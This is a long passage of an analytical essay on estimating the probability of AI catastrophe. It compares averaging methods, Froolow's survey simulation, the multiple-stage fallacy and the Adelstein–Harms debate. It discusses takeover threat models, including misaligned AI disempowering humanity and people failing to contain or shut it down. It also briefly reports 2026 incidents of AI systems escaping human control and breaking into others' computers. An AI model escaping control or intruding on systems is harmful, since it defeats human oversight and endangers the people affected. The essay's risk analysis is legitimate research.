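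The three researchers then drew one published estimate at random for each of the seven factors, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting number of civilisations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and was below 1 in 30% of the draws. When they replaced the published estimates with their own ranges, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and 52% of the draws were below 1.

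Most of this low tail comes from the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues gave the underlying rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how hard it is for chemistry to produce life. Even with every other factor fixed at the most optimistic published value, 41% of the draws were below 1.

In the simple example, each draw gives a probability that the galaxy is empty, and the 21% is the arithmetic mean of those probabilities. The average number of civilisations is misleading because the question was whether there are any. In an AI chain, the product P is already the probability of the event in question, so the same reasoning supports using the arithmetic mean of P.

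### Froolow's simulation

In 2022 a health economist who writes online as Froolow applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for a contest run by the Future Fund. The fund, a philanthropy, put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if someone built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most mental work). It had said that a figure as low as 3%, for example, would make it change direction.

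Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He based his questions on Carlsmith's steps but assumed that AGI had arrived, dropped the 2070 deadline, and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. The table gives the average answers. The last column, which is a new calculation, divides the difference between the two products among the steps.

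| Step, if AGI exists | All 42 | 14 experts | Log share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% | −5% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% | 8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 23% |
| It gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 2% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% | 62% |
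| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 10% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% | 100% |

To simulate one estimate, Froolow picked a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. He did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

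The products are lopsided because high answers cannot make up for low ones. If most answers for a step are around 60%, drawing a 10% divides the product by six, but drawing a 100% multiplies it by only 1.67. When Froolow repeated the simulation with Carlsmith's own figures, varying each by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's total, so the effect needs wide disagreement about at least some steps.

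His headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. Using odds avoids a contradiction that arises when taking the geometric mean of probabilities. If a step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the geometric mean is 9.9%. The geometric mean of its probabilities of failing is also 9.9%, though the two should add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for both.

Froolow also looked for the step that best separates safe worlds from dangerous ones. He compared the answers drawn in simulations with a total below 3% to those drawn in simulations with a total above 35%. In his results section, the most useful question is whether people could stop a misaligned system from taking over. (The question about deliberately catastrophic tasks was also informative, but he set it aside because such a task could kill most people anyway.) In his conclusion and in the summary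 of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the most useful question is instead how likely the alignment problem is to turn out to be easy. He doesn't explain the change. The first question corresponds to Carlsmith's fifth step and the second to his third, and these two steps also have the largest covariance shares among Carlsmith's reviewers.

### The objection to the geometric mean

The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products is 9.7%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. One reader of the essay pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the overall probability of catastrophe, which is more than the headline figure.

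Expected loss also depends on the arithmetic mean. It equals the loss a catastrophe would cause multiplied by the mean of P, however P varies around that mean. Another reader illustrated this with a bet on two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability, and you win only if both land heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, it is worth taking at any chance above 20%, and at 25% you would gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance of winning, which would lead you to refuse the bet.

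The simulation also explains only part of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6%. Froolow calculated the 18.7% using the geometric mean of the odds for each question. When a reader asked for arithmetic means instead, he multiplied them and got 9.74%, close to the simulations' arithmetic mean of 9.65%, as expected when the draws are independent. Changing the average used for each step therefore removes about half of the original figure, even without the simulation. The rest of the drop comes from using a geometric mean for the final products.

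The geometric mean of odds is useful for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event. Supporters cite two large tests in which it did this better than the arithmetic mean. Extremely confident forecasters may know something, and the arithmetic mean almost ignores the difference between 1% and 0.01%. But Froolow described his products as possible worlds, each with its own level of risk. Averaging over possible worlds is a different task from pooling opinions, and the arithmetic mean gives the overall probability.

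### The objection to shuffling the answers

A simulation that draws each step's answer from a different person treats the answers as unrelated. Suppose one person gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99% for all six. Their products are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If the simulation shuffles their answers, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most of the simulated people give 10% for some steps and 99% for others, which neither real person does.

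The same thing happens with real answers. The next table uses Froolow's results for his own survey and new calculations for the ten people who gave figures for all of Carlsmith's steps.

| Group and type of average | Answers shuffled | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Froolow's respondents, arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Froolow's respondents, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
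| Carlsmith and nine reviewers, arithmetic mean | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Carlsmith and nine reviewers, geometric mean | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Shuffling cuts the arithmetic mean nearly in half in both groups, since people who gave high answers on one step tended to give them on others. It cannot change the geometric mean of the products, because the average of a sum of logarithms is the same however the terms are paired. Froolow's geometric mean changes slightly only because he used odds and some answers were missing. The type of average makes much more difference than the shuffling. Even without shuffling, the arithmetic mean for Froolow's respondents is more than seven times the geometric mean.

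Shuffling also spreads a few very low answers over a larger share of people. Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave a probability below 10% for at least one step, for a total of 19 such answers. After shuffling, at least 37% of the simulated people would have such an answer.

Sandberg and colleagues also treat the Drake factors as uncorrelated. They tested two ways the factors might be connected, including gamma-ray bursts affecting many planets at once, and found only modest effects. Their conclusion is less sensitive to correlation than Froolow's because one factor with an enormous range produces most of their low tail. Froolow's low tail depends more on combining answers from several steps.

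### Froolow's replies

Froolow agreed that correlation was the strongest argument against his method. He found more correlation between his respondents' answers than chance would produce, but most of it involved the alignment question. Merging steps to leave four also produced many low-risk worlds. He estimated that shuffling might have lowered his result by about half, and considered this tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. That is a fair defence of his claim that the distribution is lopsided, but a weaker one of his claim that half of all worlds fall below 3%, because an error of that size could move many worlds across that threshold.

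He said he only weakly preferred the geometric mean to other averages and that his main point was about the distribution. He compared the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where the chance of fire is 10% a year. A builder then tells you that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and the others have a 1% chance. You would then want to find out who wired yours, because the right response is to replace the wiring if the bad electrician did it and to do very little otherwise.

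The example shows why the spread matters when someone can investigate before acting. An owner who cannot investigate still faces a 10% chance of fire and should insure on that basis. Froolow recommended that funders spend more on discovering whether the risk is high or low. This advice holds regardless of the 1.6% figure, but it depends on research being able to reveal the differences between his simulated worlds, and some of those may only be differences between respondents.

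Froolow tried removing the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step. Only the containment step still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The headline figure of 1.6% had therefore depended on about four low answers per step. Similarly, leaving Thorstad out of Carlsmith's table raises the geometric mean from 1.4% to 4.7%, but the arithmetic mean only from 10.6% to 11.8%.

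### Combining a chain with an outside forecast

The choice between averages also arises when someone mixes their own chain with other people's forecasts. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, starts with claims that would each be a reason to reject the argument for AI catastrophe. In August 2026 he gave, for example, a 25% chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe and a 20% chance that people can align superintelligent systems. Combining his probabilities in a flowchart gave a 42.22% chance of doom.

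He then compared this with the median superforecaster's 0.88% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which counted the death of more than a tenth of humanity as a catastrophe, so the real disagreement about extinction may be even larger. Robins trusted the superforecasters' general record more than his own, but noted that they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. He decided to give them 60% of the weight:

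0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He called the weight largely arbitrary and said he could have made the adjustment logarithmically. With the same weights, averaging the logarithms of the two probabilities gives 4.1%, and averaging their log-odds gives 4.9%. The choice of scale changes his answer by a factor of about four.

It also changes which number matters. The institute's survey had three deadlines. For each one, the table shows the result Robins would have got using the superforecasters' median and keeping his 42.22% unchanged. The last two columns are new calculations.

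| Superforecasters' median | Linear average | Average of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% by 2030 | 16.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.88% by 2050 | 17.4% | 4.1% |
| 2.4% by 2100 | 18.3% | 7.6% |

The linear average hardly depends on the superforecasters' estimate, despite its 60% weight. Even if they had said zero, the average would be 16.9%. A 1% relative rise in Robins's own 42.22% raises the linear average by 0.97% of its value but the logarithmic one by only 0.4%. So on the linear scale, it is worth arguing about one of Robins's own steps but not about whether the superforecasters should have said 0.88% or 0.1%.

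The linear average is appropriate if Robins thinks there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters' figure is the right one to act on and a 40% chance that his is. The logarithmic averages make more sense if he sees the two figures as imperfect readings of the same evidence, each likely to be wrong by some factor. There is no general rule for choosing between these interpretations.

Robins had used a harsher method the year before, in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). He multiplied a flowchart estimate of 30.63% by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed unworried too. Multiplying by 0.2 is the same as giving 80% of the weight to a forecast of zero. His 2026 post gives slightly different figures for the previous year, 37.5% before these discounts and 3.38% after them.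 Applying the old discounts to the new flowchart estimate of 42.22% would give 3.8%. On the log scale, changes in the flowchart account for only 7% of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42%, and the change of method accounts for the rest. Robins also attributes most of the increase to the method.

### When very low figures matter

Suppose a government gives Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step and the superforecasters' 5% an even chance of being right. If it accepts his other figures, its P is 2.9%. If the superforecasters had said 0.5% instead, P would be 2.6%, and even an estimate of 0% would leave it at about 2.6%. The weight on Carlsmith's 40% matters more, because reducing it from a half to a quarter, with the superforecasters still at 5%, would lower P to 1.8%.

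The same tenfold change has its full effect on the P of anyone who holds the low figure. A superforecaster who moved from 5% to 0.5% on that step would divide their own P by ten, and their log ratio with Carlsmith on the step would grow from 2.1 to 4.4. Log shares measure disagreement between people who, like these two, each have a definite estimate.

Low figures can also matter to an undecided government if it can learn which one is right before it acts. Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost whenever P is above 1%. With Carlsmith's other figures, a fifth step of 40% gives a P of 5.1% and a fifth step of 5% gives 0.6%, so finding out which is right might save the cost of the programme. Research that could only distinguish a fifth step of 5% from one of 0.5% would not change the decision, because P is below 1% in both cases.

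## How cutting the argument into steps changes the result

Carlsmith chose to divide his argument into six steps. Another author could divide the same argument into three or twelve. If both authors were consistent, they would reach the same P, but they could still disagree about which step matters most, because a step that covers more of the argument usually has a lower probability.

### Splitting and merging steps

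Suppose a chain has three steps with probabilities of 25%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 8%. The 25% step accounts for 55% of the distance from certainty, the 40% step for 36% and the 80% step for 9%. Now suppose the 25% step is split into two events with a probability of 50% each. P is still 8%, and the two events together still account for 55% of the distance, because ln 0.5 + ln 0.5 = ln 0.25. But each accounts for only 27%, so the 40% step now ranks first.

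Splitting a step can also change which step contributes most to a disagreement. Carlsmith's fifth step, permanent disempowerment, has a log share of 65% in the gap between him and the superforecasters. He could have divided it into three: AI systems gain enough resources to threaten human control, people fail to contain them, and nobody ever reverses the result. If he gave each of these 74% and the superforecasters gave each 37%, the products would still be 40% and 5%, but each new step would have a log share of 22%. The trillion-dollar damage step, at 30%, would then rank first without any change in either side's views.

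Carlsmith did the reverse in an appendix to his report, restating the argument in three steps. He gave 65% to advanced systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to unsafe ones disempowering humanity catastrophically. The product is 4.55%, which he again rounds to 5%. The last step accounts for 52% of the distance from certainty in this version, compared with at most 31% for any step in the six-step version.

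Merging steps can also change what they require. The short version has no separate step for strong incentives, so its 35% covers worlds with and without them. In the long version, the 80% for strong incentives times the 40% for the difficulty step gives 32%. The other three percentage points must come from the 20% of worlds without strong incentives, which implies that Carlsmith gave the difficulty step a 15% chance in those worlds.

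The combined share of a group of steps is safer to report. The last three steps of Carlsmith's chain have a combined log share of 122% in his gap with the superforecasters, and any consistent way of dividing that part of the argument gives the same total. Moving a group's boundary would change its total. For example, Carlsmith separates his fourth step from his fifth at a trillion dollars of damage. If the threshold were ten trillion, the fourth step would cover more of the escalation and probably take some of the fifth step's share.

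The number of steps also affects comparisons that change every step by the same proportion, because each step has an elasticity of 1 however little of the argument it covers. In Carlsmith's six-step chain, the disempowerment step accounts for one sixth of the total change in P. If it were split into three steps, they would together account for three eighths.

### How small errors build up

Splitting a step leaves P alone only if the new figures multiply to the old one, and people who consider each piece separately may not give figures that do. Someone who understates each of six steps by a tenth of its value multiplies P by

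0.9⁶ = 0.53

Six steps that should each be 80% have a product of 26%. At 72% each, their product is 14%.

On a log scale, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps if every error goes in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If each of the six figures is about a tenth too high or too low at random, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.9 if every figure is a tenth too low.

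A long list of steps can make a likely event look unlikely. Suppose an event with a true probability of 90% is split into 24 steps that must all happen. A listener who gives each step 95% gets a total of 29%. To recover the 90%, the listener would have to give each step 99.6%. That is less than five percentage points higher, but it raises the odds of each step from 19 to 1 to about 227 to 1.

These errors distort P more than they distort a comparison between people. If two people understate every step by the same proportion, both totals are too low, but their log ratios and log shares are correct. A reluctance to write extreme figures also distorts the comparison, because it mainly affects the person with extreme opinions. Suppose one person believes each of ten steps is 99% likely and another believes each is 80% likely. Their totals should be 90% and 11%, a factor of 8.4 apart. If the first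 person won't write anything above 90%, the factor shrinks to 3.2.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named arguments that reach a low probability by listing stages and multiplying their probabilities. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination that summer.

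One of the three parts Yudkowsky identifies in the fallacy is failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages having happened. If a factory's bulbs either all work or all fail, with equal probability, then a box of ten has a 50% chance of all working, because if one works, so do the rest. Multiplying a separate 50% for each bulb gives about 0.1%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won several contests. He adds that even people who know to condition on earlier stages tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

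Neglecting alternatives is another part of the problem. If there are several ways to reach a stage, not every listed step has to happen, and the product is too low for that reason alone. Yudkowsky did not think this affected Silver's forecast much.

He also argues that people prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list of stages can drive the overall probability towards zero even when the listener supplies every figure. This gives a motivated sceptic a reason to keep adding stages. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this effect, because they would have hesitated to write down figures such as 90% and 80% for the last two stages, which the markets' 74% required.

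The Trump example supports the first part less firmly than it seems to. Traders in 2016 knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, whereas Silver in 2015 had to average over all the ways he might pass them, including narrow escapes that would have left him weak. Applying the markets' average of 86% per stage to all six stages would have given Trump a 41% chance in August 2015, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim that anyone should have given that estimate. He accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable at the time, but objects to the reasoning behind it.

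### Defences of multiplication

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, freezing dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied to each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He wrote that he had made every probability conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong, and had said so in a footnote. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had considered other routes to revival and found them too unlikely to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up.

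Kaufman conceded that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and called this a reason to trust such estimates less. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example of this difficulty using Kaufman's figures, which implied about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and prosperous industry. Such an industry would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival, so the chance of failure at nearly every later step should be lower.

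Kaufman defended the method by pointing out that businesses regularly use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and paying. He reported that these predictions do much better than guessing the final figure directly. Another reader recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. This evidence is stronger than two hand-picked failures, but it applies only partly to AI. A business can measure the conditional probability it needs, such as the fraction of account holders who go on to pay, whereas nobody has a sample of worlds in which AI has caused a trillion dollars of damage from which to measure the probability of the next step.

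Several readers objected to the word "fallacy". The chain rule is a theorem, so any mistakes lie in the figures or in the claim that every event is necessary. One reader complained that the name blurs this distinction and so lets critics dismiss an estimate for having many stages without showing which of its figures are wrong.

Carlsmith had already listed all three of Yudkowsky's problems in his 2021 report and accepted that they might affect his estimate. But he noted that an argument with very few premises can hide how many conditions its conclusion depends on, and that a bias in one method of estimation doesn't make another method better. He used his three-step version partly to test for such biases. It gave almost the same overall probability, but this is weak evidence against them because, as he admitted, he was used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

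Kokotajlo, Garfinkel and the superforecasters gave direct estimates of the probability of catastrophe that were higher than the product of their steps, as Yudkowsky's account predicts. This comparison can't show which figure was better, because a direct estimate may overlook obstacles that listing the steps would reveal.

### One belief behind several steps

People often fail to condition one step on another because they overlook a common cause. Suppose that governments and companies are equally likely to respond strongly or weakly to early AI accidents. The invented figures below show how the response would affect two steps like Carlsmith's fourth and fifth.

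| Response to early accidents | Over $1 trillion of damage | Permanent disempowerment, given that damage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Weak | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Unknown, with equal chances | 60% | 40% | 24% |

The 40% in the bottom row is higher than 30%, the simple average of 10% and 50%, because damage on that scale is three times as likely if the response is weak. Once the damage has happened, the probability of a weak response rises from 50% to 75%, so the next step has a probability of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%. Someone who forgot this update would use 30% and get 18% for both steps instead of 24%.

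The same table shows why a large log share can mislead. Imagine that one person is sure the response will be strong and another is sure it will be weak. Their totals for the two steps differ by a factor of 15. The log shares assign 41% of this gap to the damage step and 59% to the disempowerment step, but the two people disagree about only one thing. In general, the effect of a belief on ln P is the sum of its effects on the individual steps:

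change in ln P = Σ (change in ln pᵢ due to the belief)

The log shares show which steps the belief affects, but the two people have to explain their figures to identify the belief itself. Splitting one of those steps doesn't change the sum of their shares, so the question "what do you think governments will do after an accident?" is as important in a chain of six steps as in a chain of twelve.

The same events can also raise the estimated risk at one step of an argument and lower it at another. In August 2026 Robins revised his estimate after a year of incidents in which AI systems had escaped human control or broken into other organisations' computers. The systems' behaviour made him less confident that greater intelligence leads to better morals, which raised his estimate of the risk. But companies and officials had paid attention to the incidents, which lowered his estimate by making him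 more hopeful that people could identify and stop a dangerous system. He still gave them only a 30% chance of doing so in time. The overall effect of the incidents on his total depended on both changes.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

All these problems came up in an exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book and put the probability that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He named five things that could prevent this and estimated the probability of each, assuming the others had failed. The table converts his estimates into the chance that each safeguard fails.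 The last three columns are new calculations.

| Step | Probability | Maximum upward factor | P if the step were certain | Share of the distance from certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 1.11 | 2.9% | 3% |
| 2. Ordinary training fails to make them safe | 30% | 3.33 | 8.6% | 33% |
| 3. Better alignment methods fail too | 30% | 3.33 | 8.6% | 33% |
| 4. People do not shut AI down after a near miss | 40% | 2.50 | 6.5% | 25% |
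| 5. The AI is able to defeat humanity | 80% | 1.25 | 3.2% | 6% |

The three middle steps account for 91% of the distance from certainty. Adelstein's total would rise to only 3.6% if he became certain of the first and last steps, but to 72% if he became certain of the middle three.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, accused Adelstein of all three parts of the fallacy. He spent most of the essay on the middle steps. The third step assumes that ordinary training has already failed, but several of Adelstein's reasons for optimism about that step, such as rewarding good behaviour and training in many environments, are forms of ordinary training. Harms considered this double counting.

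He suggested merging the second and third steps, which would give alignment a 91% chance of success. Merging them leaves P at 2.6%, but it makes Adelstein's confidence easier to see. Someone comfortable with two separate figures of 70% might hesitate to write 91%. If Adelstein lowered the merged figure to 80%, his P would more than double, to 5.8%.

A correction that otherwise favoured Adelstein strengthened the double-counting objection. Harms had first taken him to mean that one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would make AI safe by default. A reader suggested that Adelstein was using the technique's name for current alignment methods in general, and Adelstein confirmed it, so much of Harms's criticism of the technique did not apply to Adelstein's argument. But if the second step already covers current methods in general, fewer methods remain for the third, and its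 70% chance of success needs support from methods that nobody has invented yet.

On the fourth step, Harms listed what a successful shutdown would require. The AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance, the chance of meeting them all is 33%, well short of Adelstein's 60%. Using 33% instead would raise Adelstein's P to 4.4%.

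Harms took the 80% from an illustration in Adelstein's review and used a method he had himself criticised. His five conditions are also closely related. An accident frightening enough to unite governments would very likely be noticed, and governments that had united and won would be more likely to agree on a ban. The chance of meeting all five conditions could therefore be well above 33%, even if 80% is a fair estimate for each one alone. Harms's better argument for a low figure is that governments might respond to an accident by taking over the research and racing one another.

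Harms gave another example of how splitting can push an estimate up. To survive the next hundred years, humanity has to survive each of them. A person who knows little about the year 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving it, but doing so for every year implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century. Harms was objecting to Adelstein's remark that an "outside view", a general judgement that doesn't rely on the details, justifies uncertainty about each step. He argued that someone estimating the fourth step of a particular story has already committed to the details.

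He complained that the chain leaves out people misusing AI, a gradual loss of human influence, and dangers nobody has thought of. Adelstein had already given about 8% to other ways AI might be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the complaint affects how much the 2.6% covers more than whether it is correct.

Adelstein anticipated the charge in his review and answered that he had explicitly assumed at each step that the other safeguards had failed. He thought Silver's stages were different because a candidate who passed the first three would very probably pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that had escaped an early shutdown might still be unable to kill everyone. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply. Even at 90% for each of his five steps, the product is only 59%, so anyone nearly certain of doom has to be extremely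 confident about every step. A reader of Harms's essay made the similar point that an argument can be improbable because it needs many things to be true.

This defence is convincing for the form of the estimate and for the last step, where 80% is a plausible result of conditioning, but less so for the second and third steps. If ordinary training failed, that would be evidence that alignment is difficult, which should make better methods more likely to fail too. Adelstein gives each failure a 30% chance. He may have started from a lower figure for the third step and raised it, but the reasons he lists don't suggest that he did. The two estimates also share a cause, his view that present AI systems are basically well behaved. Harms thinks no existing system is aligned and that they look friendly only because they are too weak to do serious harm. He described their difference over training as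 probably the hardest to resolve. Together these steps account for 66% of Adelstein's distance from certainty, so most of his optimism may depend on his view of present systems.

The gap between the estimates for the fourth step overstates the disagreement about it. Harms's institute sees a global ban as its greatest hope, and he argued that anyone whose optimism depends on a ban is agreeing with the book's claim that the technology is too dangerous to build. He would have preferred two stages, one for whether people build superintelligence, which a frightening accident might prevent, and one for whether things turn out fine if they do. Adelstein's figures for the second, third and fifth steps multiply to 7.2%, which is roughly his estimate of the chance of catastrophe in a world that builds superintelligence and never shuts it down. That is above the 5% minimum that Harms thinks an informed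 person should give once superintelligence exists, but still far from the book's conclusion.

Liron Shapira, who hosts a series of debates on AI risk, also pressed Adelstein about the fallacy, in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). Shapira puts the probability of doom at 50%, about 19 times Adelstein's figure. To reach 50% through the same five steps, he would have to give each of the middle three a higher probability than Adelstein does. Leaving any of them at Adelstein's 30% or 40% would cap the total at that figure, even if every other step were at 100%.

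## Several routes to catastrophe, and chains for survival

Adelstein's 2.6% covers only one route, meaning one of several distinct chains that could each end in AI catastrophe. He gave about 8% to the others, so his total is nearly 11% if the two figures don't overlap. With more than one route, the steps no longer all have an elasticity of 1.

### Elasticity with several routes

If the routes are mutually exclusive, so that at most one of them can happen, their probabilities add up:

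P = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ

Each R is the product of the steps on its own route. Raising a step by 1% raises every route that uses it by 1% and leaves the others alone. Dividing the change in P by P gives

elasticity of step i = (sum of Rₖ over the routes that use step i) / P

A step's elasticity is therefore the share of P that comes from routes that include it. Suppose P is 10%, with 5% from each of two routes. Halving the probability of a step that only one route includes lowers P to 7.5%, and showing that the step is impossible still leaves 5%. A step that both routes include still has an elasticity of 1, so halving its probability halves P.

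Carlsmith thought that routes outside his six steps would add a percentage point or two to his 5.1%. Each of his steps then has an elasticity of 0.72 to 0.84 if only the main route uses it. The elasticity is 0.24 for each of Adelstein's five steps, so halving any one of them would lower his whole estimate from 10.6% to 9.3%. If Liron Shapira's 50% covers every route, it should be compared with Adelstein's 10.6%, and the two estimates differ by a factor of 4.7 instead of 19.

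The formula needs an adjustment when some routes require the step to happen and others require it not to. Suppose someone gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance, and puts the risk at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. P is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%, and 77% of it comes from rapid progress. But raising the 40% also lowers the 60%, which reduces the risk from slow progress, so the elasticity is 0.62 rather than 0.77.

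Routes can also overlap. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, gives the formula for independent routes:

P = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₘ)

If two independent routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 5%, the total probability P is 9.75% rather than 10%, because both happen in 0.25% of cases. Blocking one route helps only if the other would not have caused the catastrophe anyway, so the elasticity of P with respect to a step on one route is the probability that only this route happens, divided by P. In this example, the elasticity is 4.75 / 9.75, or 0.49. If each route has a probability of 80%, P is 96% and the elasticity falls to 0.17, so halving the probability of a step on one route lowers P only to 88%.

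### A floor under P

A second route also limits how much one very low estimate can widen the gap between two totals. On the six steps alone, Carlsmith's P is about 233,000 times Thorstad's. If Thorstad had put the third step at one in a million instead of 0.1%, the factor would be 233 million. If both men added a separate route of 1%, their totals would be 6.1% and 1.0%, a factor of 6.1, and lowering Thorstad's third step from 0.1% to one in a million would barely change that factor.

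The 1% is invented, and Thorstad might well reject it. Someone who finds one route extremely improbable may have a general reason that also applies to the others, such as a belief that new technology rarely escapes human control. The floor is only as high as the sceptic's estimate for the remaining routes, so it's worth asking for that estimate before arguing about how small the first one should be.

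Log shares don't work directly when P is a sum, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. The gap in percentage points can still be divided, first among the routes by subtraction and then among the steps of each route by the logarithmic mean method. If A gives two routes 5% each, and B gives the first almost nothing and the second 2%, the first route accounts for about five points of the eight-point gap, and it can't account for more than five however small B's figure is.

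### The case against one universal product

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue against calculating all AI risk as a single product. They separate four kinds of cause: AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives on their own, people using AI to do harm, failures inside organisations, and competition that rushes systems into use. Multiplying capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and other factors would make the total risk zero whenever one factor was zero. But a system with no autonomy could still help a terrorist, and one action could do lasting damage even if the system never ran again. They conclude that anyone who treats a factor as necessary has to justify it for the particular route to catastrophe.

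This is a good objection to a formula for AI risk in general. It is weaker against Carlsmith's chain, which concerns one kind of catastrophe, in which people lose power to AI systems that make plans. If no such systems exist, that catastrophe is impossible. Reading his 5% as the total risk from AI would be a mistake.

Sienicki and Sienicki also split the probability of a permanent loss, E, according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe, C, happens:

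P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E and not C)

They use "permanent loss" to mean extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, or a lasting loss of human influence. The second term covers cases with no sudden disaster. People might hand decisions to automated systems one after another until they could no longer take them back. Carlsmith's fourth step requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, so his chain would miss a peaceful handover. He thought almost any seizure of power by AI systems would involve damage on this scale. Both views can be right, since a gradual handover might not involve systems seeking power.

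A safety measure can reduce the risk of permanent loss while raising one of the conditional probabilities in the product, so someone who looked only at that step would think the measure had made things worse. Suppose a disaster C has a probability of 10% and one case in five causes permanent loss, E, so the risk of permanent loss through C is 2%. A safety measure then cuts the probability of a recoverable disaster from 8% to 3% and that of a permanent one from 2% to 1.5%. C now has a probability of 4.5%, and P(E given C) has risen from 20% to 33%.

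Their four routes can interact, for example when competition weakens the safeguards against misuse, so adding up their probabilities would require accounting for overlaps. The framework includes neither probabilities nor a way to account for overlaps, so nobody can calculate an elasticity from it as it stands.

### The objection that survival is the chain

Howes's formula multiplies the probabilities of escaping each route. If there are many ways to fail, survival requires avoiding all of them. Nate Soares raised this objection to Carlsmith's report. His own estimate used Carlsmith's three-step version of the argument, and the table compares his figures with Carlsmith's. The log shares are new calculations.

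| Step (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced planning systems are feasible | 65% | 85% | 9% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 35% |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity catastrophically | 20% | 95% | 55% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | |

Measured by log shares, the last step accounts for more than half of the gap. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought the form of the argument also contributed. He applies the point about people preferring middling probabilities to arguments for both catastrophe and survival. If each step gets 50%, catastrophe is 1.6% likely when it requires all six steps, but 98.4% likely when survival requires all six. He feared that Carlsmith's total depended mostly on whether the chain led to catastrophe or survival.

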